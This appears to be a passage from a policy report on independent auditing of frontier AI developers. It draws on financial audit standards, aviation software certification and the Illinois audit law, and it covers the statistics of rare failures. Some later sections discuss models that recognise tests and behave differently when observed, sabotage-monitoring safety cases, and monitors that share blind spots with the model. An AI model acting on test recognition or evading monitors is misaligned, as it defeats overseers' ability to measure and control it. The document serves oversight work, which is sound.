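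A regulator's staff can also face pressure from within their own agency. FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing on rudder cable protection on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. CAISI is in a weaker position than the FAA because it has no general power to keep a model off the market. Its influence comes mainly from its findings, which matter less if nobody else can read them.

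### Could an internal audit team be protected?

Many large companies have an *internal audit* team, which checks the company's controls and reports to a committee of the board. The White House accord calls for something similar at AI developers. Such a team could see far more than a visiting evaluator, including failed tests and arguments about what they mean, but it would face the same pressures as Boeing's unit members.

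The table compares the protections for those members with the position of a safety tester at a large AI developer in California.

| Protection | Aviation unit member | AI developer's internal tester |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval of the person | The FAA approves each new member | None; the company chooses |
| Freedom from pressure | Supervisors can face penalties for interfering | SB 53 bars retaliation for reporting serious dangers |
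| Someone outside to tell | FAA engineers who work on the same project | State or federal authorities, which have no engineers on the project |
| Disclosure by the company | Safety-critical details, before approval | Published frameworks and risk summaries, partly redacted |
| Penalty for abusing the system | The FAA can withdraw the company's authority | No delegated authority to withdraw |

California's law is better than the table may suggest, because it protects the employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. But it is designed for someone who has decided to report a grave danger. The unit member who asked about repeated activations of MCAS had only a technical doubt, and colleagues explained it away. An AI tester who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities during a test may be in the same position. They need to be able to discuss an awkward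 result with an expert outside the company before anyone calls it a danger.

The MAX case also suggests that an internal team should have a *duty*, not just a right, to report certain events, so that no individual has to choose between loyalty and candour. These events should include test results that contradict an assumption in the developer's safety case and significant changes to a model after testing, such as further training before release. Boeing's redesign of MCAS was also a significant change made after testing.

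Developers could introduce much of this without a new law. The board committee required by the accord could appoint the head of internal audit, set the team's pay and approve any dismissal. It could pay the team in cash rather than company shares, whose value may depend on a timely launch. An outside auditor could receive the team's reports directly and repeat some of its tests. American financial auditing works roughly like this. The outside auditor may use the internal auditors' work after checking their competence and objectivity, but remains solely responsible for the opinion.

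A company that wrote these rules could also repeal them, perhaps when a launch was running late. To give an internal team protection comparable to that of Boeing's unit members, the law would have to make interference an offence and name an agency to receive the team's reports. That agency would need engineers who could understand the reports, and $10 million a year will not pay for many engineers.

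## What the assessor may see and how firm the opinion is

A developer's internal team sees its safety work every day, but an outside assessor sees only what the developer shows it, often for just a few weeks. The assessor then signs an opinion that people outside the company will rely on. Two assessors may both call a model safe even if one has only read a summary of the safety tests and the other has repeated them.

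Financial auditors have rules for deciding how much evidence is enough and for telling readers how much confidence an opinion deserves. AI auditors have begun to use the same terms, but they lack most of the experience that gives those terms meaning.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an assessor intends an opinion to give its readers. In the annual audit of a listed company, the auditor seeks *reasonable assurance* that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the auditor must gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an "appropriately low level".

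An auditor's opinion gives a high degree of confidence, but not certainty. An older standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1001*, described this assurance as "reasonable, but not absolute", because of the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. A forged invoice can look just like a real one, and colleagues committing fraud together can confirm each other's stories.

*Limited assurance* takes less work. An accountant who reviews a listed company's quarterly accounts mostly questions managers and compares figures. Suppose a retailer's stock of phones has risen by 30% while its sales have fallen. The accountant might accept the managers' explanation that a new phone was about to go on sale, if it fitted the other figures, whereas an auditor doing the yearly audit would attend a stock count.

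An auditor states that the accounts fairly present the company's position, while a reviewer reports only that nothing they saw suggested the accounts needed material changes. Readers can learn little from the reviewer's conclusion unless they know how thoroughly the reviewer looked.

### Materiality and sampling

Auditors look for *material* mistakes, not every mistake, and the PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its definition of "material" from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. A $5,000 error wouldn't matter to a large bank's investors, but it could matter at a tiny company if it turned a loss into a profit. For each account, the auditor sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the most error the account can contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially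 wrong.

Auditors also rarely check every item. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor checks every twentieth item in an account of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. The other items probably contain errors at a similar rate, so the auditor projects an overstatement of 20 × $3,000, or $60,000, for the whole account. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the projected error would exceed it. The auditor would normally check every very large item rather than sample from them.

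Auditors also use sampling to test a company's controls. Suppose a manager must approve every payment, and the auditor will tolerate missing approvals on up to 5% of them. The auditor picks 60 payments at random and finds that all were approved. If 5% of all payments lacked approval, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about 4.6% of the time, so the auditor can reasonably accept the control. When the paperwork for a sampled payment is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts that payment as a failure.

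Sampling more entries from a company's sales ledger won't help an auditor find sales that were never recorded there. The auditor has to start from the shipping documents and check that each shipment has a matching sale in the ledger. Similarly, an assessor who works only from a developer's own lists of safety tests and models will miss any test or model the developer left off, such as a model trained for internal use.

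For AI, the best substitute for shipping documents is probably a record of the computing power used, because training a large model takes so much of it. An auditor who found a month of heavy use with no matching project could ask what it was for. But Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors with limited access will probably have to trust a developer's figures.

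### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a simple formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- *Audit risk* (AR) is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor approves them anyway.
- *Inherent risk* (IR) is the chance that a material misstatement arises in the first place, before anyone considers the company's controls.
- *Control risk* (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it.
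- *Detection risk* (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own procedures then miss it as well.

The auditor cannot change the company's inherent risk or control risk, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work. Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, and judges inherent risk to be 80% and control risk 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%.

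In 1,000 sets of accounts like this one, material misstatements would arise in 800. The companies' controls would prevent or correct half, leaving 400. The auditor can miss at most 12.5% of those, or 50, which is 5% of the 1,000. If the controls were useless, control risk would be 1, all 800 would remain, and the auditor could miss only 6.25% of them. The auditor therefore has to do much more testing when controls are weak.

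The PCAOB cautions that the model is not a complete mathematical formula, and the figures in it are judgements. An auditor who puts inherent risk at 0.8 is estimating it rather than measuring it, but has probably seen many similar companies and can compare them with decades of known frauds and corrected accounts.

### Which risks anyone can estimate for an AI developer

In the AI version of the model, a seriously wrong safety claim replaces the misstatement in the accounts. An example is a false claim that an AI system cannot help a novice make a biological weapon.

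Inherent risk is the hardest of the three to estimate, because there are few frontier developers, each new model differs from the last, and nobody has a long record of how often such claims prove false. One expert might estimate it at 0.05 and another at 0.8, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A cautious auditor can avoid this dispute by setting inherent risk at 1, the maximum, as financial auditors sometimes do.

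Auditors could estimate part of the control risk. A developer should restrict access to a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. An auditor could pick 60 occasions when employees obtained access and check that each was approved. The developer makes far fewer decisions to release models, so the auditor could examine all of them. These checks would show whether staff followed procedures, but not whether the developer's safety tests would catch a dangerous ability. If the auditor therefore also sets control risk at 1, detection risk must be 5% or less.

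The opinion therefore depends almost entirely on the auditor's own tests. Researchers can at least study detection risk by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the three teams with deep access found the planted flaw, and the fourth team, which lacked that access, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, but too little to establish a detection rate. If each team had only a 50% chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 12.5% of planted flaws, an assessor would need to succeed in 23 independent exercises without a failure. Real flaws may also be harder to find than the ones researchers know how to plant.

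In the formula, detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses a problem the company has already missed. An auditor who reruns the developer's own tests will tend to miss the same problems the developer did. In the worst case, the auditor misses all of them and detection risk is 1. With inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, audit risk is then 40%, the same as with no audit.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes *confirmation*, in which outsiders check the developer's own assessment, from *robustness* work, in which they use different methods. Confirmation can reveal scoring mistakes and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. But an auditor who wants a low detection risk also needs robustness work, especially for abilities that the developer's tests were not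 designed to find.

Materiality is also hard to judge for AI models. Investors care mainly about what a company is worth, but people rely on AI models for very different reasons, so a hospital may worry most about wrong medical advice and a government about hacking. Safety problems also have no common unit like the dollar, so an auditor can't add them up and compare the total with a tolerable amount. One workable rule would be to treat a problem as material if knowing about it could have changed the decision to release the model.

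### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Without reliable probabilities, an AI auditor can at least describe how deeply it looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. In the table, a "black-box" auditor can see only a model's inputs and outputs, a "grey-box" auditor can also see some of its internals, and a "white-box" auditor can see all of them.

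| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with several versions of the model and the option to turn safety filters off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
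| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
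| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice of the time AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach that level. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

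Since January, staff from Accenture and METR have gained employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, which probably goes beyond AAL-1. But an AAL-3 auditor would also have authority to examine anything it wanted, and someone other than the developer would have to pay it. Anthropic pays Accenture and can end METR's role at any time.

AAL-1 is similar to an accountant's quarterly review. Its conclusion takes the same negative form, for instance that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor can make positive statements, such as that it reproduced the developer's test results and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. But the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A financial auditor has to seek reasonable assurance about fraud as well as error, so even AAL-2 is weaker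 than the assurance shareholders expect from an ordinary audit.

The higher levels also protect against what the paper calls *abstraction errors*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected. Readers who took this as a verdict on the whole company might not realize that its employees use an internal version with fewer safeguards and permission to do much more.

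Cost should not be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that California counts as a large frontier developer.

The levels describe access and effort, but they have no measured success rates. An AAL-2 assessment should find more flaws than an AAL-1 assessment, but nobody knows how many more. Researchers could begin to estimate the detection risk at each level by giving many teams the same flawed model with different levels of access.

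### An Illinois audit from appointment to publication

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers large frontier developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

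From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires these companies to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement starts the same day, although a developer that has only just reached the thresholds gets 90 days. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report, so the public may wait well beyond January 2028 for the first one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

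The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a joint sales business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count. No public body approves auditors in advance, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could meet that requirement by bringing in outside specialists.

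The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting. Accountants have general rules for checking whether a client complies with a law, but those rules don't cover how to test a model. The Act doesn't require the auditor to reach or even state a particular level of assurance.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This access is valuable because the public versions may omit the most important evidence. But the Act does not specifically mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that it needs to do both to judge whether the developer's risk assessments are sound, and the developer could reply that the Act covers only "materials".

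The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and it can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. An auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend its opinion later, and nobody else can check how it reached that opinion. PCAOB inspectors could not review financial audits without such records. A developer could protect its information and still allow later review by storing the auditor's notes in a sealed archive on its own premises.

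The report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
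- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The section under audit also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should compare the developer's public claims with its internal evidence. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The audit does not cover the Act's separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations", so each auditor will have to decide whether, for example, skipping one of ten promised tests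 is a material deviation.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

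State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer is allowed to make the same redactions for them as for the public. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the officials who enforce the law may be unable to tell whether a redaction covers a security detail or an embarrassing failure. The Act already exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators could let officials read the full report without exposing it to the public.

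Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, to publish the report or to follow the developer's own framework. For a first offence, the penalty for skipping an audit might therefore be no more than the cost of a thorough one, but bad publicity and the larger penalties for repeat offences should still deter most companies. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its identifying statement or to correct false information in it. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

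The results could also be used against the developer. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports might become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The advice is sensible, but it shows why a developer might prefer a narrow audit that avoids awkward questions.

### Protecting secrets without hiding problems

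The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, supports outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work but argues that it cannot replace that work, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights, and should first show that they can keep information secure. It adds that few organisations can carry out such assessments both rigorously and securely.

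Giving assessors more access carries a serious security risk, because each additional person with access is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access, note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the weights back.

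Companies in other industries routinely share valuable secrets with outsiders. Financial auditors see unpublished results that a dishonest employee could use to trade shares at a profit. Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. A company considering buying a rival often uses a "clean team", whose members can see the rival's confidential prices but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give their employer an unfair advantage.

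The comparison is convincing for documents. Risk assessments, test results and minutes of meetings about a release are no more sensitive than much of what auditors and corporate buyers already read. It is less convincing for model weights, because a leaked profit forecast mainly hurts investors, while a stolen model could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. But an auditor can study a model without taking a copy, by working at the developer's offices, on computers that the developer monitors, or inside a secure computing environment.

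A secure environment can also protect the auditor's secrets. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. For now, an auditor of a full-sized model will probably have to rely partly on a contract that forbids the developer to watch the tests.

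The forum's own analysis weakens its case for giving assessors the minimum. The forum acknowledges that reviewing a developer's methods on paper cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the tests, and that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they perform in use. An auditor who sees only documents will have both problems. The developer is also badly placed to decide what the minimum is, since it may not know which records would reveal its mistakes.

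Disagreements about access are therefore inevitable, and the Illinois Act has no procedure for settling them quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation. In financial auditing, a client that withholds important evidence risks a qualified opinion, which identifies the missing evidence, or no opinion at all. An Illinois auditor could similarly list what the developer refused to provide, because its report must describe the information it reviewed. The developer would have to publish that list unless it could justify a redaction, and the Act does not allow redactions to avoid embarrassment.

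## What testing can show about rare failures

An auditor with all the access it wants still has to decide how many tests are enough. If it runs a model through 1,000 sessions and sees nothing dangerous, it has good evidence that the model doesn't fail as often as once in ten sessions, but almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in a million. Such rare failures matter because a popular model may handle a million sessions in an hour.

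Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1980s, when computers took over the flight controls of airliners. No practical amount of testing could show that the software was safe enough, so they came to rely mainly on other kinds of evidence. Much of that evidence doesn't exist yet for AI models.

### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a run without failures proves. Suppose every session has the same probability *p* of failure and no session affects another. One session goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* sessions in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The aim is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time:

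(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a complication. A surgeon who has done 300 keyhole operations without cutting a bile duct can claim with 95% confidence only that this injury occurs in fewer than one operation in 100. If the true rate were exactly one in 100, about one surgeon in 20 would have no such injuries after 300 operations.

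A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. A tester who finds a failure, fixes it and starts again cannot simply count the earlier failure-free trials, because they were trials of a different product.

The rule would require very long tests for aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and allows each kind at most about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a target of less than one accident in ten million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by testing alone. That would take one aircraft flying day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand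 aircraft 342 years.

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

To show that an AI model meets a requirement to fail dangerously in fewer than one session in ten million, a tester needs 30 million sessions without a failure. This is feasible, because if a session lasts two minutes, 10,000 copies of the model running side by side would finish in 100 hours.

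Judging the results is harder. At one minute per session, reading 30 million sessions would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people, so a developer would probably use another model as the grader. If the grader missed half of all failures at random, the tester would need 60 million sessions to reach the same bound. If the grader always missed one kind of failure, such as a slightly wrong drug dose, running more sessions would not reveal that failure.

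Even one failure in ten million may be too many. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million sessions a day would fail ten times a day. People might put up with that if the failures were bad legal advice, but not if they were working instructions for making a pathogen.

### Why testing alone cannot certify flight software

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued against relying on tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

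They then considered two shortcuts. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

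The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the answer that at least two of the versions give. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs. If their mistakes were unrelated, two or more would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than unrelated mistakes would. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Showing by experiment that three versions don't share rare mistakes would take as long as the impossible test that this method was meant to replace.

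Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and process them quickly, because these can be tested much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed it up much. An AI model that answers separate requests is closer to the first system than to a flight-control computer. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an answer is correct may take longer than producing it.

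Littlewood and Strigini analyzed how confident an observer should be that a program will keep running without failure. They concluded that an observer who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failing, and has no other information, should give even odds that it will survive another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer would need either to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing or to have had very good reasons for confidence at the start.

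Prior knowledge is a legitimate reason for confidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when an event has not yet happened, and being "candid" rather than "conservative". An autopilot that differs in one small respect from a model with a 20-year record deserves more trust than its own tests can justify. But a good record with *other* products helps less than people tend to assume. If a company's method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all *n* of its past projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%, and a developer whose last ten models caused no disaster could claim no more than that on that evidence alone.

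The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system. Some safety software is only a few lines long, and an engineer can examine it completely. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that people had read a fixed limit into their earlier paper. They also wrote that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the judge of correct answers could be trusted. AI testers who rely on a model as grader now face the same doubt.

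### How aviation fills the gap

The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system may be "impossible" or "impractical". It starts with *hazard analysis*, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. They grade each failure by severity, and the grade limits how often it may occur. A "major" failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one at most about once in ten million.

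Because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, the design also has to include redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can fly with either one, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but a manufacturer can measure the rate for a single pump by running 100 of them for 3,000 hours, or about four months. Redundancy makes testing feasible in this way only if the pumps share no weakness, such as a common power supply, so engineers have to look for shared causes of failure and design them out.

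Redundancy helps much less with software than with hardware, because two copies of the same program share every bug. Regulators instead rely on DO-178C, the process standard for flight code, and on *traceability*, the ability to follow each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, compared with 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

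Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wings that destroy lift after landing. One requirement might be that they open only when both the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. An inspector can trace this requirement to the code that implements it and to that code's tests. The inspector can also pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If it serves none, the developer has to remove it or explain it.

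For the most critical code, the tests must also show that each condition affects the result by itself. The spoilers need three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground and one with only the engines idling. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but this method usually needs only 11 tests.

Following DO-178C does not establish a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticised the standard's predecessor. They later wrote that regulators demanded a very low failure probability, could not prove that a product achieved it, and so accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend on digital flight controls, without being able to fully verify its software. *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics admitting this.

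The record since then supports the regulators more than their critics. The A320 family has flown hundreds of millions of hours, and investigators have rarely traced a crash to flight software that departed from its requirements. This is good evidence that the process works, but it became available only after passengers had taken the risk, and the total is still well short of three billion hours. The process is less effective when the requirement itself is bad, as on the 737 MAX, where MCAS did what Boeing had specified.

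### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system that finds the runway. Its engineers train a neural network on many thousands of photographs instead of writing rules for recognising a runway. The training sets the values of millions of weights. The engineers can still write the requirement that the system must find a runway from three kilometres away in light fog. But no particular weight carries out that requirement, so they cannot usefully tell an inspector what any one weight is for.

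The coverage tests fail as well, because a network's code consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions, repeated many times, and processing one photograph may run nearly every line. The developer could report complete coverage and know almost nothing about how the network behaves when the sun is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

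EASA's main answer is *learning assurance*, which it had outlined by 2021 (Aviation Today, 2021). It shifts the checks from the code to the data and the training. The developer has to show that the photographs represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that the trained network performs well on photographs it has never processed. Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with specification down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a stage for learning, which turns the V into a W.

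What testing can show depends heavily on defining the *operational design domain*, the exact conditions in which the network may be used. For the runway camera, these might include the time of day, the visibility and the width of the runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a trial on a collision-avoidance system that produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had. This case was relatively easy because the system's neural networks compress large tables of recommended manoeuvres. Engineers can compare a network's output with the table, but they have no table of correct answers for a chatbot.

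Europe is still drafting its aviation rules for learned systems. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. They cover networks trained on fixed datasets and leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) opened a further draft for comment until 12 August, adding systems that learn by trial and error and operations in which no human may be present.

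The FAA has been less specific. Its 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. This distinction is sensible because a test result for a system that keeps changing applies only to the version tested. Frontier models are usually fixed between updates, so they would mostly fall into the easier category, but they are updated often.

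### Open-ended use and models that recognise tests

A runway camera has one job, so its makers can list the conditions in which it will operate. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model, because its users may ask it to check a tax return, adjust a dose of chemotherapy or find a flaw in a bank's software.

The rule of three assumes that the test sessions resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose a developer draws 30 million test sessions at random from last year's conversations and finds no failure. The rule then gives an upper bound of one failure in ten million sessions. If a hospital group later connects the model to its prescribing system, that bound doesn't cover prescribing, because the sample contained nothing like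 it.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption in another way, because attackers don't send random requests. They try hundreds of phrasings until one gets past the safeguards, and may then post it online. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in ten million sessions could then happen every time someone pasted it in. For misuse, an assessor would do better to report how long a skilled team took to defeat the safeguards than to estimate a failure rate.

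A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that recent frontier models adapt slightly to who the user appears to be, and that newer ones no longer reveal this in their visible reasoning. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests, but engineers had written the cheating software on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. A model may develop this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

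Even partial recognition of tests makes the calculated bound on the failure rate too low. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30 million clean test sessions, only three million then provide evidence about real use, so the bound should be one failure in a million rather than one in ten million. If the model recognises every test, the sessions provide no evidence about ordinary use. An auditor who doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises can't correct for this.

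One remedy is to examine real sessions instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, objected that sampling would not let auditors anticipate new problems. Real sessions give a fairer estimate of present failures, but auditors have to invent tests for future uses, and a model is most likely to recognise invented tests.

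### Structured safety arguments, interpretability and monitoring

Supporters of AI certification can reply that aviation combines testing with other kinds of evidence, and that AI developers could do the same. The usual way to combine evidence is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

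An AI developer might claim that a model used inside the company will not sabotage its research. The developer could support this by arguing that the model rarely attempts sabotage, that a separate monitoring system catches nearly all attempts, and that staff can undo any damage. A critic can challenge any of these specific claims much more easily than a general assurance that the developer tested the model thoroughly.

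A safety case can also bring in redundancy. Suppose the developer wants at most one undetected attempt in ten million sessions. It could show that the model makes an attempt in fewer than one session in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean sessions, and that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts, which takes 300 staged attempts with none missed. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in ten million, after about 300,000 tests rather than 30 million. (The confidence is a little lower, because either bound could be wrong.)

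The multiplication has the weakness that Knight and Leveson found. It works only if the monitor catches the model's real attempts as reliably as it catches staged ones. If the monitor is a similar model with similar training, it may miss just the kind of attempts that the first model makes. A developer could reduce this danger by building the monitor differently and having outsiders devise the staged attempts, but testing could not prove that no shared blind spot remained.

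A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. An AI safety case written by the developer's own staff shortly before a launch would be prone to the same mistake, so someone outside the company should be paid to find the flaws in it.

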